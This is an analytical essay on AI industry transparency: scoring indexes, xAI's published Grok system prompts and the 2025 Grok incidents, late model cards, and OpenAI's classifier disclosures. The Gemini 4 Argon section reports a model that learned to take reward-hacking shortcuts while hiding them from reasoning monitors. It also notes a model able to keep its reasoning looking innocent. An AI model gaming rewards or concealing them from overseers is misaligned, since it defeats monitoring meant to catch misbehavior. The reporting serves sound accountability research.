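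The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, while the September group averaged 45 percent. Early adopters of executive pay plans were also more likely to use them, but the gap here could have a simpler cause. The first group included most of the leading AI developers, which publish more about their models and would probably have done so without the commitments.

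Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues' text gives an average of 17 percent, with 11 companies at zero, but their detailed scores give 23 percent and ten zeros. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the detailed scores and zero in the text. Companies have some reason to disclose little here, because describing security measures can weaken them. But each of the three indicators on weights was met by at least one company, so some disclosure seems possible.

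Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92 percent. That score can mislead because half of the 16 companies made no audio or image models and so earned the points without doing anything. Every company earned a point for joining a forum to share safety information because they all belonged to the same government consortium. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them.

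### Grading twelve safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Twelve did so, and six others that had promised had not. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most such efforts remain voluntary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. A framework could earn from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, and "we will" earned more than "we may consider".

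Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework combining the best provision any company had adopted on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest on governance, where the combined framework would score 75 percent and the median was 20. For example, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had a management committee for AI risk, OpenAI had a strong advisory group and Anthropic had an executive responsible for its policy, but no company had all three.

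The frameworks scored especially badly on features that would make them binding. By the seven tests, few were specific or tied to a consequence. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users could get around them. The highest score for a commitment to halt development if safeguards fell short was 50 percent, which only four companies reached. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with the findings of outside testers. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for improving a company's own risk management than for holding it to account.

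The benchmark is deliberately demanding. AI risk management is much younger than aviation safety, so a score of 34 percent doesn't mean that Anthropic has a third of the safeguards it needs. At least one company has accepted each provision behind the 54 percent figure, but a single company might still find it difficult to combine them all. Stelling and colleagues disclose a possible conflict of interest, since their organization, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which ranked third. The results are partly out of date because Anthropic has replaced the version of its framework they graded.

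### Why a score is not a record of conduct

The projects rank the same companies very differently.

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 53% | Not graded |
| Anthropic | 46 | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 41 | 77% | 20% |
| Amazon | 39 | 67% | 18% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 83% | 33% |
| Meta | 31 | 67% | 21% |

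OpenAI ranked first on the White House commitments but seventh in the index, while IBM ranked first in the index but earned only about half the points for the commitments. Both results can be right because the index includes dozens of questions about data and computing power that the commitments didn't cover. But someone who wants to call a company responsible or irresponsible can often find a score to support it.

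A point for publishing is weak evidence that a company changed its behavior. In the index, a company can earn a point for stating that it doesn't have some information and naming the supplier that does. A clear description of a poor practice earns as much as a clear description of a good one. The White House study looked for evidence of action, but a company may have been testing its models or sharing information before it promised to. The framework scores reflect only what companies wrote. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4, a version of its chatbot model, without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share test results. The omission couldn't lower the framework's score. A company could also score well with a clear threshold for dangerous capabilities that is far too high to catch them, a case of means–ends decoupling.

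A missing point does not prove a breach either. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, companies did not promise the White House that they would publish evidence of what they had done. A company that guards its model weights well and says nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed. Companies may also share some information only with governments or other companies. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes developers as increasingly sharing information in private, while public reporting improves unevenly.

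Researchers also overlook things that companies have published. When the index team compiled six reports in 2025, it also searched with an AI agent. On average, the agent found relevant information that the team had missed on 13 questions per company, and the team found information that the agent had missed on 8. Any study of this kind therefore probably gives some zeros for information that was published but not found.

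Companies that know the criteria can write answers to fit them. In 2025 the index team gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer to each question for the first time. The answers became more alike, and almost all of IBM's followed the format of the examples. Some of IBM's answers were still substantive. It was the only company that named its licensed data sources, and the only one that released code with which outsiders could train and run its model. Both disclosures exposed it to criticism or competition. But IBM's total score of 95 combines these with answers that carried no such risk, and a reader has to look at the individual answers to tell them apart.

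### Do scores prompt companies to disclose more?

Supporters of scoring reply that it lets readers see and compare gaps in disclosure. When one company meets a criterion, its rivals have a harder time claiming that nobody could. Legislators can also use the results to see which information companies are unlikely to volunteer. Scoring has these benefits even if nobody treats the total score as a measure of virtue.

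The index provides some direct evidence that scoring may also lead companies to publish information they would otherwise have kept private. In the reports they wrote for it in 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. For three developers, new information accounted for about half of their points. Some of it was easy to disclose, such as statements by several companies that they had used no human labor to create training data. Other companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used. Some companies also set up internal procedures for preparing these disclosures, which changed their conduct, but only in how they report.

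In 2025, scores rose by an average of 9.71 points after companies saw their initial results and responded. That figure overstates how much new information they disclosed, because companies could also gain points by clarifying an answer or correcting a scorer's mistake.

Wan and colleagues offer model weights as another example. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing on protecting weights, while they found that 8 of 13 had done so, and they credit the index with prompting some of the new disclosures. But only six companies appear in both studies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already earned at least one point on weight security in the White House study, and Meta earned none in either. IBM is the only company in both studies that went from no points to some. The index may have prompted the others to say more, but comparing the two totals can't show whether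 it did.

Disclosures made for a score can also disappear. AI21 Labs published its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, then left them out in 2025. The number of companies willing to write a report for the index fell from 14 to 7. One company that declined said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency didn't suit companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses. Among those scored in 2025, five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) finished close together in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. If so, the index can discourage a company from falling far behind its rivals, but gives it little reason to disclose information it has reason to withhold.

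None of the three studies traces a new safeguard or a delayed release to a score. To make such effects easier to find, Wang and colleagues propose that companies publicly report, six months after making a commitment, what they did about each part and whether they would have done it anyway. Outsiders would still have to take the company's word on whether it would have acted anyway, but if a regulator or court ever obtained internal records, they would have specific claims to check against those records.

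## xAI's published instructions for Grok

Outsiders can compare a published system prompt with the chatbot's behavior, which they can't do with most of the documents the scoring projects counted. The best-documented case is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its chatbot, Grok, has its own website and answers people who tag @grok in posts on X, Musk's social network. Grok caused two scandals in the spring and summer of 2025, and xAI began publishing Grok's instructions after the first.

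### May 2025: an unauthorized change and three promises

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the @grok bot's prompt without authorization, according to the xAI statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). For several hours, Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player's salary or the renaming of a streaming service. There is no evidence that South Africa has sponsored or organized killings of white farmers (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated company policy. It did not say who made the change or how that person got around its existing review process.

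A similar incident occurred in February 2025, when users discovered that Grok had instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it. He added that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do. xAI was claiming to favor openness, then, roughly three months before it published any of Grok's instructions.

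Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes three promises xAI made after the May incident. The company would publish its prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review. It would also set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

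xAI posted the prompts within days, but they could not show what had happened on May 14. As a commenter pointed out in isaacfrond's *X Reveals Grok System Prompt*, a discussion thread on the forum Hacker News, the repository began with a single upload and had no earlier history. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* described the text as mostly technical and found no sign of political influence. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, another news report from that week, drew attention to a line telling Grok to be "extremely skeptical". Whether that counts as political steering depends on what Grok is supposed to doubt, and the unauthorized prompt had reportedly told it to doubt mainstream narratives. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that this may be why Grok questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust on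 May 15.

### July 2025: the wrong line in plain sight

Over the weekend of July 4, xAI added two instructions to the public prompt. One told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The other told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as they were well substantiated. The Verge, a technology news site, reported the change on July 7. On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism and called itself "MechaHitler".

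The new lines looked like the obvious cause. Hansen, a programmer and cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that the latest update was more aggressive than earlier ones. xAI soon deleted the "politically incorrect" line, though eWeek reported that the company kept the line about the media.

xAI itself gave a different cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of the company's statement of July 11, and *Groks instructies* reproduces it at greater length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI said, an update to code "upstream" of the @grok bot had started adding a set of outdated instructions to the bot's prompt. To find the harmful ones, staff ran ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and observing how the answers change. They blamed three lines. One told Grok to tell it like it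 is and not fear offending politically correct people, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. With these instructions, Grok tended to join in with whatever hatred a thread already contained. xAI switched the bot off on X at 3:13 p.m. on July 8, after about 16 hours.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts. He had first guessed that the published lines were to blame, and corrected himself after xAI's statement. If xAI was right, careful readers of the repository had found a plausible explanation but missed the actual cause. The outdated instructions also told Grok to be extremely skeptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream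 authority or media, much as the prompt published in May had done. xAI did not count that sentence among the harmful ones.

xAI's explanation is detailed and embarrassing to the company, which makes it more credible, but outsiders couldn't repeat the tests behind it. It also doesn't clear the published lines, which encouraged similar behavior and were public when the outdated instructions took effect. And Musk's own account was different. xAI's statement called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". On July 12, in a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

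Both accounts can be true, since an instruction may trigger behavior that training has made possible. The programmer Ian Bicking made this point in a comment that appears in Willison's posts tagged "system-prompts". Bicking argued that a small change of prompt does not turn other companies' models into Nazis, and that xAI must therefore have taken less care over safety than its competitors.

### What a prompt can and cannot explain

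The New York Times provided the best demonstration of what published prompts can reveal, in an analysis that The Decoder summarizes in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, which lets programmers query a model directly. The reporters repeated the questions to see how the answers changed under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the July 6 prompt, it named the left. By July 11, its answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right. A version for businesses that ran without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, which is further evidence that the prompt was responsible.

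The same experiment shows that a prompt only partly explains how a model behaves. Grok's answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, presumably because of its training, about which xAI has disclosed little. Grok 4, released on July 9, sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering questions about controversial subjects, and this behavior also seems to have come from training. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI responded with a comment in the public prompt saying that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". The prompt recorded a temporary repair but did not show the original cause.

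Search results can also alter Grok's answers. When people asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the viral "MechaHitler" posts and answered "MechaHitler". Someone could have read the entire prompt without predicting this answer.

Other software can also change or block an answer. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes a separate model that filters incoming requests. The rules such a filter has learned are not in the system prompt. Users had suspected hidden controls even before the May incident. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder reported that when someone asked for more openness about any other controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

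### A repository that stopped

By November 2025, xAI's repository covered more than the @grok bot. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of companies by a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, lists prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 and a feature that explains posts on X, as well as text that xAI adds to API requests. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their leading chatbots.

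Staff updated the repository by hand and, where the order of events is clear, published changes after making them. On July 11, xAI said that the new @grok prompt "will be published". On July 15, it announced that it had changed Grok 4's prompts to deal with the surname problem and the searches for Musk's views, and had shared the details on GitHub. Between November 1 and 14, xAI gave Grok 4.1 to a growing share of users without telling them, according to TechRepublic's *Grok 4.1 Now Available to All Users*. xAI next updated the repository on November 18. If that was the new model's prompt, some users had been talking to Grok 4.1 for more than two weeks before xAI published its instructions.

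As of September 2026, xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI on GitHub, had last updated the instructions there on November 18, 2025. It was still updating other repositories on September 10, 2026, including the algorithm that selects posts for users' X feeds. Readers also remained interested in the instructions. The number of open issues, which are comments or requests that nobody has closed, rose from 46 in October 2025 to 66 in September 2026.

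Meanwhile, xAI released Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 and Grok Bot, a set of agents that work inside other programs, according to the release list on its *Grok Voice 3.0* page. The company may have left Grok's older chat instructions unchanged for ten months, although it had changed them several times in July 2025 alone. But it could hardly have launched Grok Bot without writing new instructions. An unmaintained repository can still make a company look open. About six months after the last update, the *grok-prompts* page on SourcePulse, a directory of code projects, described the repository as "actively updated" beside an automatic check that labeled it inactive.

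### Confirming that the published text is in use

Asking the chatbot for its instructions is not a reliable check. In July 2025, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, which cost $300 a month, would not show its instructions. Willison first took this as secrecy, then found evidence of a display bug. He also noted that when the chatbot did produce a prompt, it might have found the one for ordinary Grok 4 by searching, and he concluded that outsiders had no way to tell.

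Willison proposed that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes into use. That would prevent delays and forgotten updates, but the July failure shows that it wouldn't be enough. xAI publishes templates with gaps for other software to fill, and in July other software added instructions that were in no published file. An outsider needs to know the complete text the model received, including everything other software added.

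One solution would be for the company to compute a hash of its complete instructions just before they reach the model, and attach it to each answer. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if a single character of the text changes. Anyone could then hash the published text and compare the two codes. An independent auditor with access to the company's servers would have to confirm that the software computes the hash at the right point, because otherwise the company could attach the published text's hash to answers produced with different instructions.

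Without such access, outsiders can run the published prompt through the API and compare the answers with those of the public chatbot, a variation on what the New York Times did. A large and lasting difference would suggest that something is missing from the published text. A close match would be weaker evidence that the text is complete, because different instructions can produce the same answers.

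Regulators may be better placed to check xAI's system prompts. xAI declined to sign most of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but it did sign the chapter on safety and security. Companies that sign this chapter commit to including the system prompt in their model reports (Chan, 2026, *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*). The code is not legally binding, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, so a false or incomplete prompt in a report could have more serious consequences for xAI than failing to update its GitHub page.

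### Anthropic's archive

Anthropic started publishing its prompts before xAI did, and not in response to a scandal. It shared the prompt for Claude 3 once, in March 2024. Since August 2024 it has regularly published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps, and it has promised to log changes. Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), the July edition of the same comparison, notes that the published prompts do not cover Anthropic's API and leave out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use, such as web search. Those descriptions are also instructions, since they affect when the chatbot looks something up and what it does with the result.

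| | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Regular publication began | May 2025, after the "white genocide" replies | August 2024 |
| Coverage | Grok 3 and 4, the @grok bot, a feature on X, text added to API requests | Claude's website and mobile apps |
| Dating | GitHub records each upload | Dated entries for each model |
| Known omissions | The instructions added by other code in July 2025; prompts for new products | Tool descriptions; the coding tool Claude Code, as of October 2025 |
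| Latest known state | No update between November 2025 and September 2026 | Prompt for Claude Opus 5 available in August 2026 |

xAI's repository once covered more kinds of product, but Anthropic has kept its archive up to date. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products, by which time xAI's repository had been idle for five months. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) praised Anthropic's continuous publication of its prompts and gave xAI an F overall, though that grade covers much more than prompts.

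The archive includes instructions on subjects in which Anthropic has an interest. In June 2026, the company suspended two models to comply with US export controls. In the prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic instructs the chatbot to confirm this if asked, and to give a fair account of the controls instead of a personal opinion. Readers can judge whether that is even-handed, whereas in February 2025 they could not judge Grok's instructions to protect Musk because those were undisclosed.

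Readers of Anthropic's prompt archive also have to trust that the text is complete. No failure like Grok's in July has tested the archive, so Anthropic's better record may partly reflect a lack of opportunities to find gaps. The archive also has the main limitation of any published prompt, which is that it doesn't show how the model was trained. In 2025, a user recovered a document of about 14,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic confirmed that the document, which it had used in training to shape Claude's character, was authentic. The document was probably more important than any single line of the prompt, but the archive did not include it.

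### Two readings of xAI's release

On the favorable reading, xAI published prompts that most of its competitors withheld, and outsiders used them. Journalists reported the "politically incorrect" line before the worst posts appeared, the New York Times linked changes in Grok's answers to particular prompts, and Willison could show that xAI's explanation of July 8 involved unpublished text. He could show this only because there was a public repository to check the text against. The prompts are also specific, and GitHub kept a dated history of them for six months, whereas xAI revised its safety framework without publishing any account of the changes.

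On the unfavorable reading, xAI answered a scandal with the easiest of the three reforms it had promised. Posting a text file takes minutes, while reviewing every change slows down a company that likes to adjust its chatbot overnight, and monitoring around the clock requires staff on every shift. Outsiders can't see whether xAI did either of the harder two, but the July incident provides some evidence. Grok started using the outdated instructions at 11 p.m., and xAI said that it noticed the bad answers "on the morning of July 8" and switched the bot off that afternoon. If staff were monitoring Grok overnight, they did not stop it. Reviewers may have checked every change to the prompt as promised and still missed this one because it was in other code. That would be means–ends decoupling, since xAI would have kept its promise without preventing the harm.

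Publication seems to have changed what outsiders could learn, but there is much less evidence that it changed what xAI did. The clearest opportunity for it to do so came on July 7, when the new instructions were already news, but xAI left them in place until Grok had praised Hitler. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that xAI then deleted the "politically incorrect" line but soon brought back a version that asked for "empirical evidence". Users discovered the searches for Musk's opinions by watching Grok work, so they could have complained about them without the repository. When xAI later stopped updating the repository, the only visible penalty was a poor grade from a nonprofit.

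xAI responded to another scandal in much the same way in July 2026. Users found that Grok Build, its programming tool, was uploading entire folders of their files to the company's servers. In one test, the tool sent about 27,800 times as much data as its task required, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu, in *SpaceX开源Grok Build* (2026). Musk promised to delete the data, and the company turned off the uploads and released the tool's source code within about a day of the backlash, as Willison (2026) describes in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. The code contained some of the tool's prompts, including one that told its subordinate agents to keep their own instructions secret. It also still contained the upload function, which the company had disabled but could in theory turn back on from its own servers. Outsiders could read all 844,530 lines of it and still had no way to check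 whether the company had deleted their files.

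## Model cards: a late report from Google and two fuller disclosures

Outsiders can run a published system prompt themselves, but they can rarely repeat the safety tests in a model card, so they depend on what the developer reports and when. In spring 2025, Google released its most capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and published nothing about its safety test results for three weeks. In two more informative disclosures from autumn 2026, Google described a mistake in training, and OpenAI published the error rates of a tool that detects images of child sexual abuse.

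### Three weeks without a card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, calling it experimental and saying that it beat rival models by "meaningful margins". TIME reported that Google offered it to all of its hundreds of millions of free users within days. On April 2 a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

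| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What Google published |
|---|---|---|
| April 16 | 22 | First model card |
| April 28 | 34 | 17-page update with results of specific safety evaluations |
| May 9 | 45 | Revised card |
| June 17 | 84 | Full technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models |

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated April 16, has seven numbered pages. It gives the model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, most of them beside the scores of rival models. The safety results are much less detailed. Google reported five automated tests, and only as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the main test of whether the model's text broke Google's content rules, violations fell by 3.6 percentage points. That could mean a fall from 5 percent to 1.4 percent or from 30 percent to 26.4 percent, and the difference would matter to a business deciding whether to use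 the model.

Google also listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework but gave no results. The main safety limitations it named were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy". According to the card, an internal council reviewed the test data and decided whether to release the model. Staff may have used the safety results properly, but outsiders could see neither the results nor the council's reasons.

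The April 28 update supplied some of the missing information. Google concluded that the model showed significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The company said outside testers had taken part but did not name them.

In the first card, Google had also promised reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". The update arguably delivered that upcoming report. However, the opening paragraph of the May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) no longer mentioned regular reports, and said only that Google might update its cards from time to time. The new version was dated, but readers needed the old copy to notice the removal.

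### What Google had promised

Critics said the missing model card broke three public commitments. In July 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on major new models, including the safety evaluations it had conducted. Google could not easily argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro was too weak to be covered, because it had claimed that the model led the benchmarks. In October 2023 the company accepted a voluntary G7 code that called for public reporting on capabilities and limitations. At the Seoul summit in May 2024 it promised transparency about its risk assessments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial information too sensitive to justify disclosure.

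The passages that Nolan and Kahn quote from these promises set no deadline, so Google, like the companies with open-ended buyback plans, could always say that the report was on its way. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that a Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate".

The Seoul promise on outside testing was less open to interpretation. Companies agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments took part in assessing risks. When journalists asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google did not answer.

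On August 29, 2025, 60 British parliamentarians published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The campaign group PauseAI UK organized the letter and now lists 63 signatories on its page, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (PauseAI UK, 2025) calls the release a "troubling breach of trust" and asks for a definition of deployment that includes any publicly accessible model, a timetable for future safety reports, and the names of outside testers with the dates of their work.

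Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model. It also told TIME that it had shared the model with three outside groups, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it said the institute had received the model only after March 25, so the government's testers could not have influenced the release. Google disclosed these details under public pressure after withholding them for months, too late for anyone to act on them before the launch.

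Google defended the timing by calling the release "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said on April 3 that such releases were limited, that Google used them to collect feedback, and that it would publish a card when the model went into production. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) described this as Google's general practice. The label can be reasonable for a trial with a few thousand testers, but Google had already opened the model to everyone when Doshi gave this explanation. The parliamentarians replied that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". If the company alone decides when a model stops being experimental, it also decides when its promise to report takes effect.

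Other companies also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool and published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, six weeks after the model's release, but TIME reported on August 29 that no such report existed. PauseAI UK's director said his group had singled out Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

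### What a late report can still do

Outsiders can act on test results they see before a release. Customers can wait, a government can ask for a delay, and researchers can point out a missing test while the company still has a reason to run it. Once millions of people use the model, withdrawing it costs money and embarrasses the company, so a result has to be much worse to have the same effect. By then the company also knows how the launch went and can tailor its report to that.

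A late report also leaves outsiders unsure when the tests took place. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, saw two possible explanations for Google's thin April card. Google might have released the model before finishing its tests, or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until full release. The first would be a failure of safety practice and the second only a failure of disclosure, but outsiders could not tell which had happened. The testing dates requested in the letter would help them find out.

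A launch-day card also comes too late for outsiders to influence the launch, but it shows that the tests it describes were complete by then. It also prevents the company from waiting for the public's reaction before deciding what to publish.

Google's April 28 results could still inform later decisions, such as whether a business should build on Gemini 2.5 Pro in May. Google also published them before *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report that it had said would follow the end of the preview. If the March release was only a trial, outsiders had some safety results before the real launch, but a trial open to hundreds of millions of people had already exposed the public to most of the risk.

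### Gemini 4 Argon: a penalty in the wrong place

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026), published on October 1, 2026, reports that trusted cybersecurity defenders received the model first, without the usual limits on hacking, while developers, businesses and consumers had to wait. On October 13, Google explained its safety work in a post titled *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Some users therefore had the model for nearly two weeks before Google published that account, but they were a selected group, so the release fits the idea of a limited trial better than the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

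In the post and the accompanying report, Google admits a mistake in training. Models like Argon write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to catch misbehavior, including shortcuts, or reward hacks, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes a set of tests might store the expected answers. Developers penalize shortcuts so that models learn to avoid them. In one training run, Google accidentally applied such a penalty to the written reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

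During training, the model learned to mention its shortcuts less. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's report. Terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

The two trends compound. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent as the features that suggest them, every 100 shortcuts at the start would become 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones would roughly quadruple, from about 11 to about 46. A safety team that searched only for words about hacking would have concluded that the model was improving.

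Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout that run, which supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the silence. One comparison between small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a full-sized model.

This admission is credible because it goes against the company's interest. It also suggests that staff compared what the model wrote with what it did, and that they could publish an unflattering result. Other developers can use the finding to check their own training for the same fault. Google made the correction before the disclosure, so publishing did not cause it.

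But the admission did Google less harm than it might appear to. The company said the run was small and "not part of any production model", so customers had no reason to worry about the product. Dragan and Popa also used the mistake to argue for Google's current policy of not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning. Google risked less, too, because a rival had already admitted something similar. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists such a disclosure by Anthropic in August 2026.

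Candor about one mistake can also make readers too trusting about the rest. A company that found ten training faults and published only the most instructive one would look just as open as a company that found one and published it. To tell them apart, readers would need to know how many faults each company had found, or have someone independent read its internal records. A promise to report every fault of a defined type would also help, if the company made it before knowing what it would find.

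Companies sometimes leave out information because they don't have it yet, rather than because they are hiding it. Cheng notes that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. This matters for safety because such a model could more easily keep its reasoning looking innocent. Nobody knew about this ability at release because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

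### OpenAI's child-safety classifier: error rates that others can use

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier, a model that sorts images, to help detect child sexual abuse material. Online services already use hash matching, which compares an uploaded image with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and so can't recognize new ones. A classifier estimates whether a new image might show abuse, so that a service can block it or an investigator can look at it sooner.

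OpenAI published a model card with the classifier's error rates. In the commentary *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, five outside researchers considered this rare in a field where platforms rely on a few classifiers whose makers publish almost nothing (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026). One of the five, Margaret Mitchell, had helped invent the model card. The group had called for model cards on child-safety tools before, so it was inclined to welcome one.

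The card's most striking result is unfavorable to OpenAI. The main detection signal flagged about 61.3 percent of abuse images tagged as showing a Black person, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups reported. If the test images resemble those in real use, Black children are getting much less protection than children in those groups.

An organization can act on figures like these. The card also describes the trade-off between precision, the share of flagged images that show abuse, and recall, the share of abuse images that the classifier flags. Each user balances the two by choosing a cutoff. A hotline whose staff look at every report anyway could choose a low cutoff, which catches more abuse but produces more false alarms. A social network that removes images automatically might want a higher one, to avoid accusing innocent people. Either could send more borderline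 images to human reviewers because it knows that the classifier misses many images of Black victims. Google's April 2025 card offered no comparable help, because a user can't choose a cutoff based on a 3.6-point fall from an unstated level.

Rodriguez and colleagues praised the card mainly because it made the disparity visible. They acknowledged that companies fear criticism and even legal liability for admitting such gaps. Because other developers don't publish cards, nobody can tell whether their classifiers do better, so only OpenAI was embarrassed. The researchers cited evidence that greater transparency reduced racial bias in other kinds of image recognition. They also said OpenAI should investigate the causes and show improvement, neither of which it does merely by publishing the numbers.

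The figures have limits. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on restricted data from past cases, through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Ordinary researchers can't repeat the test because possessing such images is a crime in most countries. The racial tags follow US categories, which describe people's appearance poorly. OpenAI may also find it easier to be frank about a specialized safety tool than about ChatGPT, where an equally bad number could drive away far more customers.

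### Length and headings

Model cards have grown much longer. The 2025 document for Anthropic's Claude 4 models has 124 pages, according to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 92, compared with seven for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. Other developers now publish long cards too. For *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (2026), Campsie, Hall and wisdom collected 22 model and system cards in September 2026 and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or around 75 pages at 400 words a page. Anthropic's were the longest on average. OpenAI's longest was for Astra, and Grok 4.6 was the first xAI model with similarly extensive documentation.

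A very short card is still a bad sign. Google could hardly have fitted meaningful results on biological weapons, hacking and other risks into the two pages it gave to safety in April 2025. But once a card is long enough to hold the results, extra length is weak evidence of how the card affected the company. Google's reports may have grown because of the criticism in 2025, because rivals wrote longer ones, or because California began to require disclosure in 2026.

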